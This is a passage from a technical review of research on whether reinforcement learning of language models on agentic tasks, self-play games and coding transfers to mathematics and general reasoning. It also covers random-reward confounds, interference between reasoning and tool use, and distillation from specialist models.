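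The range of subjects that improved is another reason to doubt that the tool caused the gains. Chen and colleagues report that performance in philosophy followed the same trend as in mathematics, although running Python rarely helps answer a philosophy question. Better reasoning, or better control over how the model presents its answer, would more easily explain a gain there.

Other results suggest that gains in other subjects depended heavily on the format of responses. Chen and colleagues used a two-part reward that scored the format of a response as well as the answer. Without this reward, the trained model kept most of its improvement in mathematics, scoring 37.5% on the AIME 2024 competition compared with the original model's 3.2%. But it lost its improvement in other subjects, scoring only 60.2% on WebInstruct, about the same as the original model without tools. Removing the standard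 format for final answers, or the template that separated reasoning from tool calls, also eliminated most of the gain on WebInstruct.

### What decides whether training transfers

A model's starting ability matters partly because RL needs some successes to reward. Surge's original model fully completed only 16.8% of its training tasks when given four attempts at each. Giving credit for each part of a task raised the share that produced any reward to 82.7%. DeepSeek dropped synthetic tasks that its model couldn't solve even once in 100 attempts. The Hanabi results suggest that a model also needs to understand a task before it can apply what it learns in a new setting.

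This makes it harder to tell new ability from old. Surge describes its office tasks as practice in applying what the model already knew, which is close to Aschenbrenner's view that training releases existing ability. Comparing pass@k on the new tasks before and after training would help show how much the training added.

Training on varied tasks seems to help models in new environments. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in single environments and found losses almost everywhere else, while Surge and DeepSeek trained much larger models on many kinds of tasks and found gains. This is the strongest contrast between the studies, but model size could explain part of it, as it might for the two Hanabi models. Lv and colleagues held size constant and still found that more varied examples helped, but mainly when they included the kind of change that appeared in the test.

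Having a model write out its reasoning during training may also protect its skills in other environments. When Liu and colleagues removed this reasoning, the model trained in Sokoban improved by 60.7 points at Sokoban instead of 35.7. But it scored 9.2% in ALFWorld instead of 20.0%, and 25.8% in WebShop instead of 34.0%. The model trained in ALFWorld scored 1.0% in WebShop without reasoning and 30.5% with it. Liu and colleagues think that writing out each step discourages shortcuts that work in only one environment. However, models trained in WebShop or SciWorld did slightly better at Sokoban without reasoning.

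The models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, which can lower scores by itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 45.9% on MCP-Universe when it reasons before acting and 38.6% when it doesn't. Some of the losses that Liu and colleagues found may therefore have come from how they tested the models. In DeepSeek's experiment with synthetic environments, the model didn't write out its reasoning during RL but still improved on unfamiliar tools. Reasoning may matter most when training is narrow, because a model that practises in many environments gains less from a shortcut that works in only one.

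## Whether agentic training improves mathematics and general reasoning

Training on varied agentic tasks can help a model in unfamiliar environments. If the feedback claim is right, it should also help with problems that involve no environment, such as a proof or a chemistry exam question. Several research groups report such gains, ranging from half a point to more than ten points. It is harder to tell how much of these gains comes from acting on an environment, because some models improve almost as much in mathematics when training rewards them at random.

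### Large models trained as agents

The broadest claim comes from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, which concludes in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that agentic training "develops broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities". The report describes how Xiaomi used RL to train a 309-billion-parameter model on about 120,000 coding tasks, most of them based on problems that programmers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model could run commands and edit files in a working copy of the software, and automated tests scored the result. Xiaomi gave it no fixed procedure, so it had to learn when to look for the fault, when to edit and when to test. Xiaomi reports that scores rose on other agentic tasks and also in mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

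This is much closer than the earlier experiments to the kind of training that Amodei and Barnett have in mind. But Xiaomi plots the gains in a chart without giving their sizes in the text, and it describes no comparison model. A useful comparison model would get the same amount of RL on programming problems, but would have to answer each one in a single attempt without running anything. If its mathematics improved as much, the gain would come from practising programming, not from acting and seeing results. Xiaomi would also need to check whether the trained model simply wrote longer answers, as DeepSeek's Speciale did. Xiaomi evidently didn't expect coding practice to be enough, because it trained a separate teacher model for mathematics.

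Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, give exact figures for a similar experiment at Amazon. They trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights. In the "general agent" stage, the model practised about 2,000 tasks in synthetic environments, each with a database and a set of tools for reading and changing it. One task, in a music-streaming environment, was to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. After each attempt, a program checked the database and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

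| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Retail (customer service with tools) | 74.00 | 83.80 | +9.80 |
| MCP-Atlas (unfamiliar tools) | 34.95 | 42.75 | +7.80 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 73.36 | 76.39 | +3.03 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 71.21 | 73.36 | +2.15 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 94.73 | 96.16 | +1.43 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics competition) | 87.08 | 87.60 | +0.52 |

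Chang and colleagues claim only that the training transferred to other agentic tasks, and they used the last four tests to check that it did no damage. The rise on GPQA is weak evidence of a gain in general reasoning because it amounts to about six questions out of 198. The same starting model scored 71.1% on GPQA in their evaluation of the previous stage and 73.36% in their evaluation of this one, so measurement alone can move the score by more than 2 points. The previous stage had also raised the GPQA score by 3.2 points, although it taught the model to follow complicated instructions and involved no tools.

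The AIME result is even less informative. The competition has 30 problems, so half a point is less than a fifth of one problem, and two runs of an earlier version of the model on AIME 2025 differed by 4.6 points. The model also had little room to improve because it already solved 87% of the problems. In the next stage, the model trained on about 4,000 terminal and software engineering tasks. Its AIME score fell by 0.2 points and its LiveCodeBench score rose by 2.3.

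If the general agent stage had improved scientific reasoning as much as tool use, the GPQA score would have risen to about 82%, and Chang and colleagues would have noticed. But the stage lasted only 68 training steps, and the model had already imitated millions of examples of tool use during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Xiaomi used about 60 times as many tasks, which could make a benefit too small to see in Amazon's experiment substantial, so the two results don't contradict each other.

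### Games against a copy of itself

Smaller models have shown much larger gains from much simpler training. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three two-player games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation over resources, and Kuhn Poker, a tiny form of poker. The games use no external tools, but they are agentic tasks because each move depends on the opponent's responses.

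One model plays both sides. At each turn, it reads the state of the game, writes out its reasoning and chooses a move. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, and training adjusts the weights that both sides share. The opponent improves along with the model, so the model keeps winning about half its games and never runs out of difficult ones.

The training also has to allow for unequal positions, such as the first player's advantage in noughts and crosses. SPIRAL keeps a running average of the reward for each side of each game and subtracts that average from each result. If the first player averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. When trained on the same games without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

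Liu and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and other subjects. For comparison, they trained copies of the models with supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 games that a larger model had won.

| Starting model | Before (%) | After imitating games (%) | After self-play (%) | Gain from self-play (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
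| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

The first three are base models, and they gained 8 to 10 points. The other two had already been through post-training and gained 2 points or less. This suggests that much of the improvement came from skills that ordinary post-training also teaches, such as reasoning step by step and stating the answer in the expected form.

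But answer format can't explain all of the improvement. On the two benchmarks outside mathematics, Liu and colleagues gave the Qwen base models worked examples in the prompt, which showed them how to answer. The smaller model still improved by 9.5 points on GPQA and 11.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. Self-play also beat imitation for every model, though imitation alone produced more than half of the gain for the two Qwen base models.

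To find out what the models had learned, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for three patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the patterns appeared with these frequencies:

| Pattern | In games (%) | In mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72 | 71 |
| Expected-value calculation | 78 | 28 |
| Pattern recognition | 35 | 45 |

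In one poker hand, the model held the lowest card and its opponent had bet. It considered two cases, found that folding would lose one chip and calling would certainly lose two, and folded. In a mathematics problem, it had to find whole numbers m and n for which m² + 2·3ⁿ = m(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). It tried n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and found that m could be 6 or 9 when n = 3, and 9 or 54 when n = 5. Expected value is useful in fewer mathematics problems, which would explain why it appeared so much less often there.

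Splitting a problem into cases is a standard method that the model would have seen many times in pre-training, so similar percentages do not show that the habit moved from games to mathematics. The evidence for transfer would be that the model used the method more often in mathematics as its game training progressed, compared with a model that spent the same time on written puzzles. The same question is open for the Hanabi model that improved on unrelated logic problems.

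Liu and colleagues varied the opponent. When the model trained against random moves, its performance collapsed. Training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains levelled off as the model learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. These results suggest that a suitably difficult opponent matters, but they don't show whether training against one works better than training on a supply of suitably difficult problems without an opponent.

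### A successor and a partial replication

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the games teach more general reasoning. A model can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the cases and comparing their expected values. Only the second method helps with algebra and many other subjects, but a reward for winning strengthens both equally.

Stratagem therefore has GPT-4 read a sample of the games and give the reasoning two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well organised the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts over the game. Training then replaces A, the adjusted result of the game, with A·φ + 0.2·ψ. For example, a win with A = 1 counts for 0.2 if φ = 0.2 and ψ = 0, but for 1.0 if φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.5.

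Feng and colleagues compared Stratagem with SPIRAL, which they ran themselves using its official code. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 33.1% on SPIRAL's eight benchmarks before training, 37.5% after SPIRAL and 43.3% after Stratagem. The 4.4-point gain from SPIRAL was less than half the 10.5 points that Liu and colleagues had found.

The re-run partly reproduced the original result. Scores rose on six of the eight benchmarks, but Minerva Math accounted for half of the total increase. The AIME 2024 score stayed at 10%, whereas in Liu and colleagues' results it roughly doubled, from 9.6% to 19.7%. The score on AMC 2023, another competition, fell from 50% to 45%, whereas it originally rose from 42.4% to 61.6%. Both competitions are short, and the re-run appears to have used a single attempt at each problem, while Liu and colleagues averaged 32, so a difference of two or three problems could be chance.

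Stratagem's gain of 10.3 points is large, but it is ambiguous evidence for the feedback claim. The improvement over SPIRAL came from a stronger model's judgement of what good reasoning looks like. Having GPT-4 judge written solutions to puzzles in the same way would show whether the games contributed anything. Feng and colleagues also trained only two versions of one small Qwen model. For the version that was already post-trained, they compared Stratagem with SPIRAL but gave no score from before the training, so the results don't show how much either method added.

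### Coding practice without interaction

Two studies from 2025 found gains in mathematics after training on code, even though the models didn't learn by working in an environment. The earlier one, *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), used RL to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to fix real software bugs. The model received a description of the problem and the full contents of the relevant files, then reasoned in text and proposed a change, but it couldn't run the program. Its reward was −1 if the format was wrong, and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of its change matched the change the developers had accepted.

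Wei and colleagues then tested the model on tasks unrelated to fixing bugs. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. But an answer counted only if it followed a particular format, which the original model often failed to do. When the researchers also accepted another common format, the original model scored 70.9% and the trained one still scored 73.7%. About three-quarters of the apparent 10.5-point gain therefore came from formatting, leaving a gain of 2.8 points.

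Other results were mixed. The model's score for predicting a program's output rose from 61.9% to 75.5%, but a version trained by SFT reached 75.1%. Two scores on a test of using software libraries didn't change, and general knowledge barely changed. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their method prevented the model from learning through "interaction feedback" and planned to add it later. Their result is evidence that practice at one demanding task can slightly improve another, and that a model doesn't have to act on the world to get this benefit.

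The other study, *Absolute Zero* (2025), describes a model that invents its own coding tasks. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a code interpreter checks that the program runs safely and always gives the same output. The model then tries to solve these tasks and earns a reward for each correct answer. It also earns a reward for proposing tasks of the right difficulty, according to a summary of the paper on Notes by Lex.

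*Absolute Zero Reasoner* describes three kinds of task. For example, a program might square a number and add 1, so an input of 3 gives 10. In deduction, the model is given the program and the input 3 and has to predict the output, 10. In abduction, it is given the program and the output 10 and has to find an input that produces it. In induction, it is given pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 3 and 10 or 5 and 26, and has to write the program.

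This training used no problems written by people, yet Zhao and colleagues report that the resulting model did better overall in coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of such problems. That is good evidence for Silver and Sutton's argument about answers that an environment can check, but weaker evidence about tool use. Although the interpreter checks the tasks and answers, each task takes a single turn, so the model learns to work out what the interpreter would do instead of running code, seeing an error and trying again.

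### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve in mathematics even if its rewards contain no information about mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost as much as correct ones. Rewarding answers known to be wrong also raised its MATH-500 score by about 24 points. These rewards can't have taught the model mathematics, so training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

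Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the RL algorithm's limit on how much one update can change each token's probability. Suppose the limit allows an increase of at most 20%. A token at 2% can then rise only to 2.4%. For a token at 85%, the limit would be 102%, which is above any possible probability, so it never restrains the token's rise. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit holds back the rare ones more, so over many updates the model does more of what it already tended to do.

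For Qwen2.5-Math, that was reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to suit the model. This explanation is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* presents it alongside two others. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. The other is that the limit has too little effect to matter, and that strong models of several families can gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) takes a view close to the second, attributing the changes mainly to entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its choices.

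Prompting can bring out some of the hidden ability without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same research group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims that RL has improved reasoning should first show that the trained model beats the original model when the original is given a good prompt. Liu and colleagues showed this on two of their eight benchmarks.

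Using a different family of models may not avoid the problem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results differed sharply between the two versions, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's explanation is that the instruction draws out useful behavior, which some of the random updates then strengthen.

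This matters for game training because game prompts can closely resemble mathematics prompts. In Stratagem, both include an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. If an instruction followed by nonsense can prepare a model for mathematics, the same instruction followed by a poker hand may do so too.

### How the gains compare

| Study | Training task | Test | Gain (points) | Control |
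|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | 120,000 coding-agent tasks | Mathematics, code, general reasoning | Not stated in the text | None described |
| Chang and colleagues | 2,000 tasks with tools | AIME 2026 / GPQA | +0.5 / +3.0 | None described |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Three games | Average of eight benchmarks | +10.5 | Imitation: +5.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Three games | Same eight | +2.0 | Imitation: +1.1 |
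| Feng and colleagues, re-run of SPIRAL | Three games | Same eight | +4.4 | None |
| Feng and colleagues, Stratagem | Three games, with GPT-4 scoring the reasoning | Same eight | +10.3 | SPIRAL: +4.4 |
| Wei and colleagues | Software fixes, without interaction | MATH, either answer format | +2.8 | Imitation: +0.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Self-made coding tasks | Mathematics and coding | Best overall among comparable models | Models trained on human-written problems |
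| Shao and colleagues | Mathematics with random rewards | MATH-500 | +21.4 | Correct rewards: +29.1 |

Wei and colleagues guard best against a misleading gain, because they used a Llama model and checked the effect of answer format. Their gain is also one of the smallest. Liu and colleagues tested several model families and answer the random-reward objection by arguing that random opponents provide something like random rewards, which didn't help. But a model that plays against random moves is still rewarded for winning, and the game is usually very easy. Choosing the winner of each self-play game by a coin toss would be a better test.

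*Absolute Zero* appeared a month before Shao and colleagues' paper. It used Qwen2.5-7B, a relative of the model that gained so much from random rewards, but Zhao and colleagues report that their method also works with other classes of model, which makes the objection less serious. Stratagem's results come only from Qwen models. Xiaomi and Amazon started with models that had already imitated millions of worked examples, so training had less untapped ability to bring out, but neither company describes a run with random rewards.

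Even if agentic training only brings out reasoning ability the model already had, the gain could still support the feedback claim. If no other training could bring out that ability, tool use would be the reason the model solved more problems without tools. But many other kinds of training also seem to bring it out, including training with meaningless rewards.

Separating these effects would require training three copies of one model. Suppose the model initially scores 70% on a reasoning test taken without tools. After training, the copy trained in the agentic environments with random rewards scores 74%, the copy trained on written problems with correct rewards scores 79%, and the copy trained in the environments with correct rewards scores 80%. Agentic training with correct rewards has then raised the score by 10 points, but training on written problems raised it by 9.

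## Whether reasoning and tool use interfere with each other in training

If learning to use tools interferes with a model's reasoning, it could easily cancel the small reasoning gains from agentic training. Agentic training normally adjusts one set of weights for both skills, on the assumption that they will improve together. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* that the two skills compete, so joint training leaves a model worse at each than it could have been. If they are right, the feedback claim is doubtful.

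### Measuring the interaction

Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning (RL) to train three copies of the same model to answer the same questions with a search engine. Each copy wrote its search queries between special markers. The researchers counted everything between the markers as tool-use tokens and everything else the model wrote, including its answer, as reasoning tokens. They updated the first copy using only its tool-use tokens, the second using only its reasoning tokens, and the third, the unified model, using both.

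To compare the models on a question, they estimated each model's chance of success, p, from 50 attempts and converted it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A 50% chance gives 0 and a 90% chance gives about 2.2. Log-odds are convenient because adding effects together never pushes a probability above 100%.

Let B be the original model's log-odds, T the change from training on tool-use tokens alone, R the change from training on reasoning tokens alone, and I whatever is left over when training uses both. The four models then have these log-odds:

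- Original: B
- Tool-only: B + T
- Reasoning-only: B + R
- Unified: B + T + R + I

Taking the unified model, subtracting the two specialists and adding back the original leaves only the interaction:

(B + T + R + I) − (B + T) − (B + R) + B = I

A positive I means the two kinds of training achieve more together than their separate effects would predict, and a negative I means they achieve less. Li and colleagues found a negative I, which they call interference, on most questions in two sizes of Qwen2.5 and in Llama 3.1.

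### Why a negative term need not mean harm

Suppose the four models have the following accuracies on a question.

| Model | Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| Tool-only | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reasoning-only | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| Unified | 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.847 |

The interaction is 0.847 − 0 − 0.405 − 1.386 ≈ −0.94, even though the unified model is the best of the four. Tool training alone multiplied the original odds by 4, and reasoning training alone multiplied them by 6. The interaction would be zero if training on both multiplied the odds by 24, which would give an accuracy of about 86%. The unified model is less accurate than that because the second kind of training adds less once the model has had the first, but neither kind harmed it.

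Transfer between the skills would also make the interaction term negative. If training on either kind of token taught the model everything it could learn from both, all three trained models would score 0.7. The interaction would then be 0.847 − 0.847 − 0.847 − 1.386 ≈ −2.23, which could be mistaken for severe interference even though the skills transferred perfectly.

Li and colleagues found that interference was concentrated on questions that each specialist already answered well, where diminishing returns should be greatest. For example, the original model might get 25 of 50 attempts right, each specialist 49, and the unified model all 50. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the counts need a small adjustment, such as adding half a success and half a failure to each. The interaction is then ln 101 − 2 ln 33 ≈ −2.4, which counts as interference even though the unified model got every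 attempt right.

The study also found some evidence that training one skill improves the other. Li and colleagues built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the reasoning and the tool-only model wrote the search queries. On most questions, the tool-only model did better when it wrote both. Only the source of the reasoning differed, so training on search queries alone seems to have improved the reasoning too. The opposite hybrid gave a similar result, which suggests that training on reasoning improved the queries. Li and colleagues interpret both results as each skill working well with the model's basic ability. However, a model may simply work better from its own text than from another model's, and all the questions were of the kind it had practised.

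### What perpendicular gradients show

Li and colleagues explain the interference by comparing gradients, the directions in which a small change to the weights would raise the expected reward fastest. Gradients from the same kind of token pointed in similar directions across different attempts, but those for reasoning and tool use were nearly perpendicular. They argue that joint training therefore moves the weights in a compromise direction that suits neither skill.

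Perpendicular gradients suggest that reasoning and tool use are independent more than opposed. A small step along the tool-use gradient affects reasoning in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it helps reasoning if the angle is well below 90°, harms it if the angle is well above 90°, and does almost nothing at 90°. If reasoning needs a move of 3 units east and tool use needs 4 units north, a combined step can go 3 east and 4 north without holding back either skill.

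Training both skills together would slow learning if the training method limits the length of each step. With two equally strong gradients, each skill would then improve about 71% (1/√2) as much per step as it would alone, though more steps could make up for this.

Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so we should expect nearly perpendicular gradients from two unrelated skills. The result is therefore evidence against both strong transfer and strong conflict. But a gradient describes only one small training step, and slight alignments could add up over a whole run, which may explain how the tool-only model came to reason better.

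### Giving each skill its own weights

The better evidence for interference comes from DART, a training method that Li and colleagues designed to prevent it. DART freezes the original model and adds two small sets of trainable weights, called adapters. One adapter is active while the model reasons and the other while it writes a tool call, so reasoning and tool calls never update the same weights.

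Seven of the thirteen benchmarks used to test DART have questions that need a search engine, and the other six have questions that need a database query in SQL. The table compares DART with ordinary joint training.

| Starting model | Benchmarks | Joint training (%) | DART (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 7 search | 30.3 | 40.5 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7 search | 33.6 | 39.9 | +6.3 |
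| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 7 search | 35.0 | 41.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 search | 39.6 | 42.0 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7 search | 44.3 | 46.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 4 search | 48.0 | 49.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 6 SQL | 71.6 | 73.1 | +1.5 |

These are real improvements over joint training, unlike the interaction term. The extra adapter's added size doesn't explain them, because a single adapter of the same total size did about as well as ordinary joint training. DART also performed nearly as well as a system of two separate models. Both skills seem to have benefited. DART found relevant documents more often, and when it was given the same search results as the jointly trained model, it still answered more questions correctly.

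But the larger model benefited less. On the four benchmarks used for the 14-billion-parameter model, it gained 1.7 points, while the 3-billion-parameter base model gained 9.0. The larger model also belongs to a newer family, so size may not be the only reason. The gain on SQL was small too. Training lasted only 100 steps, so joint training may have caught up if it had continued. And for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a rival method whose adapters share updates reached 40.2%, achieving most of DART's improvement from 35.0% to 41.6%, so strict separation added little there.

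Training the two skills together may even help. Li and colleagues combined DART's tool adapter with the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, which did the reasoning. This combination scored 37.2% on Natural Questions, against 24.8% when the tool-only model wrote the queries. They see this as evidence that joint training does damage, but neither system used weights trained on both skills. DART's tool adapter had been trained alongside a reasoner that was also improving, which probably gave it more successful searches to learn from.

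The model could use its tool on all thirteen benchmarks, so the results can't show whether joint training makes it better or worse at reasoning without the tool.

### When tool calls get too little useful feedback

Rewarding reasoning can also discourage tool use, or the reverse. A common RL method samples a group of attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a model makes eight attempts, two might use a tool and fail while three of the other six succeed without one. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.375. Both tool attempts fall below it, so training makes such calls less likely, even if a better call would have solved the problem. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

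In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) found that their vision-language models used a tool in only 20 to 35% of attempts during RL. On about 40% of the questions where a model tried tools, all of its attempts with tools failed. The corresponding figure for attempts without tools was about 25%.

The AXPO method keeps the reasoning that led to a failed tool call and samples new calls from that point. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.8 points more than ordinary RL did. Most of the improvement came on tests that rely heavily on tools, and the model kept the reasoning gains that ordinary RL had given it. Adding 25% more attempts in this way also helped more than adding 100% more ordinary attempts. Some of the apparent conflict between reasoning and tool use may therefore come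 from a shortage of useful feedback on tool calls.

### A theorem prover that stopped using tools

Training on reasoning can nearly eliminate tool use. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Its developers trained Qwen3-32B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. The model became a strong prover, solving 84% of the problems in the miniF2F benchmark within 32 attempts. But its accuracy on function calls, such as requests to weather services and databases, fell from 89.4% to 4.6%.

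Chung and colleagues then trained it on 100 examples of using a search tool to find theorems for Lean proofs. In one example, the model has to prove that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never share a factor greater than 1. A search returns the theorem that two numbers share no such factor if a multiple of one is 1 more than a multiple of the other. The theorem applies because 3(14n + 3) is 42n + 9 and 2(21n + 4) is 42n + 8.

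After this training, accuracy on the function-call test rose to 83.8%. None of the examples had involved weather or databases, and their only tool took a single line of text. The model is unlikely to have learned from them how to choose between unfamiliar functions, fill in several inputs and make several calls at once. More likely, the specialised training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. Using 1,000 or 18,000 examples didn't improve the result, which also suggests that the model was recovering an old skill.

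Recovery from only 100 examples is somewhat less surprising than it sounds, because the model went through them 128 times and the researchers had chosen them carefully from a pool of 18,000. Qwen3-32B, the model from which the prover descends, had also written the search steps that the prover was learning to imitate. The training examples already contained calls in JSON, the format used in the test, although the paper stresses that the test used a different format for calls. A useful control would be to give the same examples to a model that had never learned to use tools. If that model improved nearly as much, the prover's earlier ability would not explain the recovery.

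The prover relearned how to call tools from the 100 examples, but not when to avoid calling them, because every example included a search. When none of the available tools was relevant, the original Qwen model correctly avoided calling one in 80.0% of cases. The prover did so in only 21.7% after the 100 examples.

The prover also solved 48 of the 186 problems in the ProofNet benchmark within 32 attempts, up from 40. But it now had the search tool, and 36 of the 48 proofs used a theorem that appeared in none of the earlier version's attempts. The gain therefore came at least partly from looking up theorems. On miniF2F, the score fell from 84.0% to 82.0%.

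The prover shows that a model can be strong at mathematical reasoning and almost unable to use tools. But SFT on a single subject is an extreme case, and the quick recovery suggests that one network can have both skills.

### Separate teachers for separate skills

Several developers now train skills separately and then combine them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* justifies this approach by describing a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse, but it does not measure the effect. Xiaomi first made a general model with supervised fine-tuning, then trained copies of it as specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and web search. It then used the specialists as teachers to train a single model.

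The last step is called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher for that subject scores each token by comparing the probability it would give the token with the student's. If the student gives a token a 20% chance and the teacher gives it 60%, the score is ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. The score is negative if the teacher gives the token a lower chance than the student does. Xiaomi also combined this with a reward for correct results.

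| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 21.2 | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
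| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software agent) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service agent) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom tasks | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search agent) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student matched or beat its mathematics teachers and kept most of the software agent's improvement, so one set of weights can hold both skills at a high level. The main failure was web search, where the student gained only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points.

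On MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, the best teacher was the starting student. If Xiaomi tried all its specialists on these tests, even those trained as agents had not become better at them. That fits poorly with Xiaomi's claim that practice as a coding agent improved general reasoning.

DeepSeek has adopted the same approach. It trained its previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with a stage of RL on mixed tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing that stage with distillation from more than ten specialist models, which DeepSeek says largely avoids the performance losses common in mixed RL.

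*GLM-5* (2026) describes a model trained on some skills together and others in sequence. Its developers first trained it on mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools in a single RL stage, and saw steady gains in all four. They then trained it as a coding and search agent, and after that on general skills such as writing. Because each stage could erode what the model had learned before, they finished by distilling from its earlier versions. Mixing reasoning with simple tool use evidently caused them no trouble, and the damage they wanted to repair came from training on one objective after another.

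### What separate training implies about transfer

Xiaomi's separate mathematics teacher and the spread of specialists both suggest that transfer is too weak to replace direct practice. But separate training also has practical advantages, since teams can work in parallel and a developer can add a skill without repeating the rest of the training.

A controlled comparison gives little support to the idea that tool use and reasoning must be trained separately. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained five specialist models, one each in mathematics, science, code, instruction following and tool use, and compared distillation from them with a single RL run on a mixture of the same kinds of tasks.

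| Training | 4B model, tool calls (%) | 4B model, AIME 2026 (%) | 8B model, tool calls (%) | 8B model, AIME 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 53.1 | 58.6 | 14.6 |
| Specialist in that skill | 72.2 | 58.4 | 64.9 | 39.9 |
| Mixed RL | 71.3 | 59.0 | 65.6 | 47.2 |
| Distillation | 72.4 | 57.5 | 62.2 | 41.0 |

Mixed RL came within a point of the tool specialist or beat it, though only 12% of the mixture was agentic tasks. It also beat the mathematics specialist on AIME 2026. The gain in mathematics probably came from science and code, because Wu and colleagues found that mathematics, science and code help one another. The weight changes from tool training were nearly perpendicular to those from the other subjects, much like the gradients that Li and colleagues measured, yet mixing the subjects did little harm. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also reports little interference when one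 model trains on five subjects at once.

The exception was instruction following, where the smaller model scored 39.8% on IFBench after mixed RL, while the specialist scored 49.0%. A see-saw effect can therefore occur for some skills even if reasoning and tool use do not conflict in general.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, found that distilled students nearly matched their teachers on the kinds of problems used in distillation but often did worse than before on harder ones, a weakness that matters more for general reasoning. Students of several mathematics teachers lost an average of 11.2 points on harder competitions. Mixed RL caused a larger loss of 15.7 points. Using more varied problems together with a stronger teacher removed the loss.

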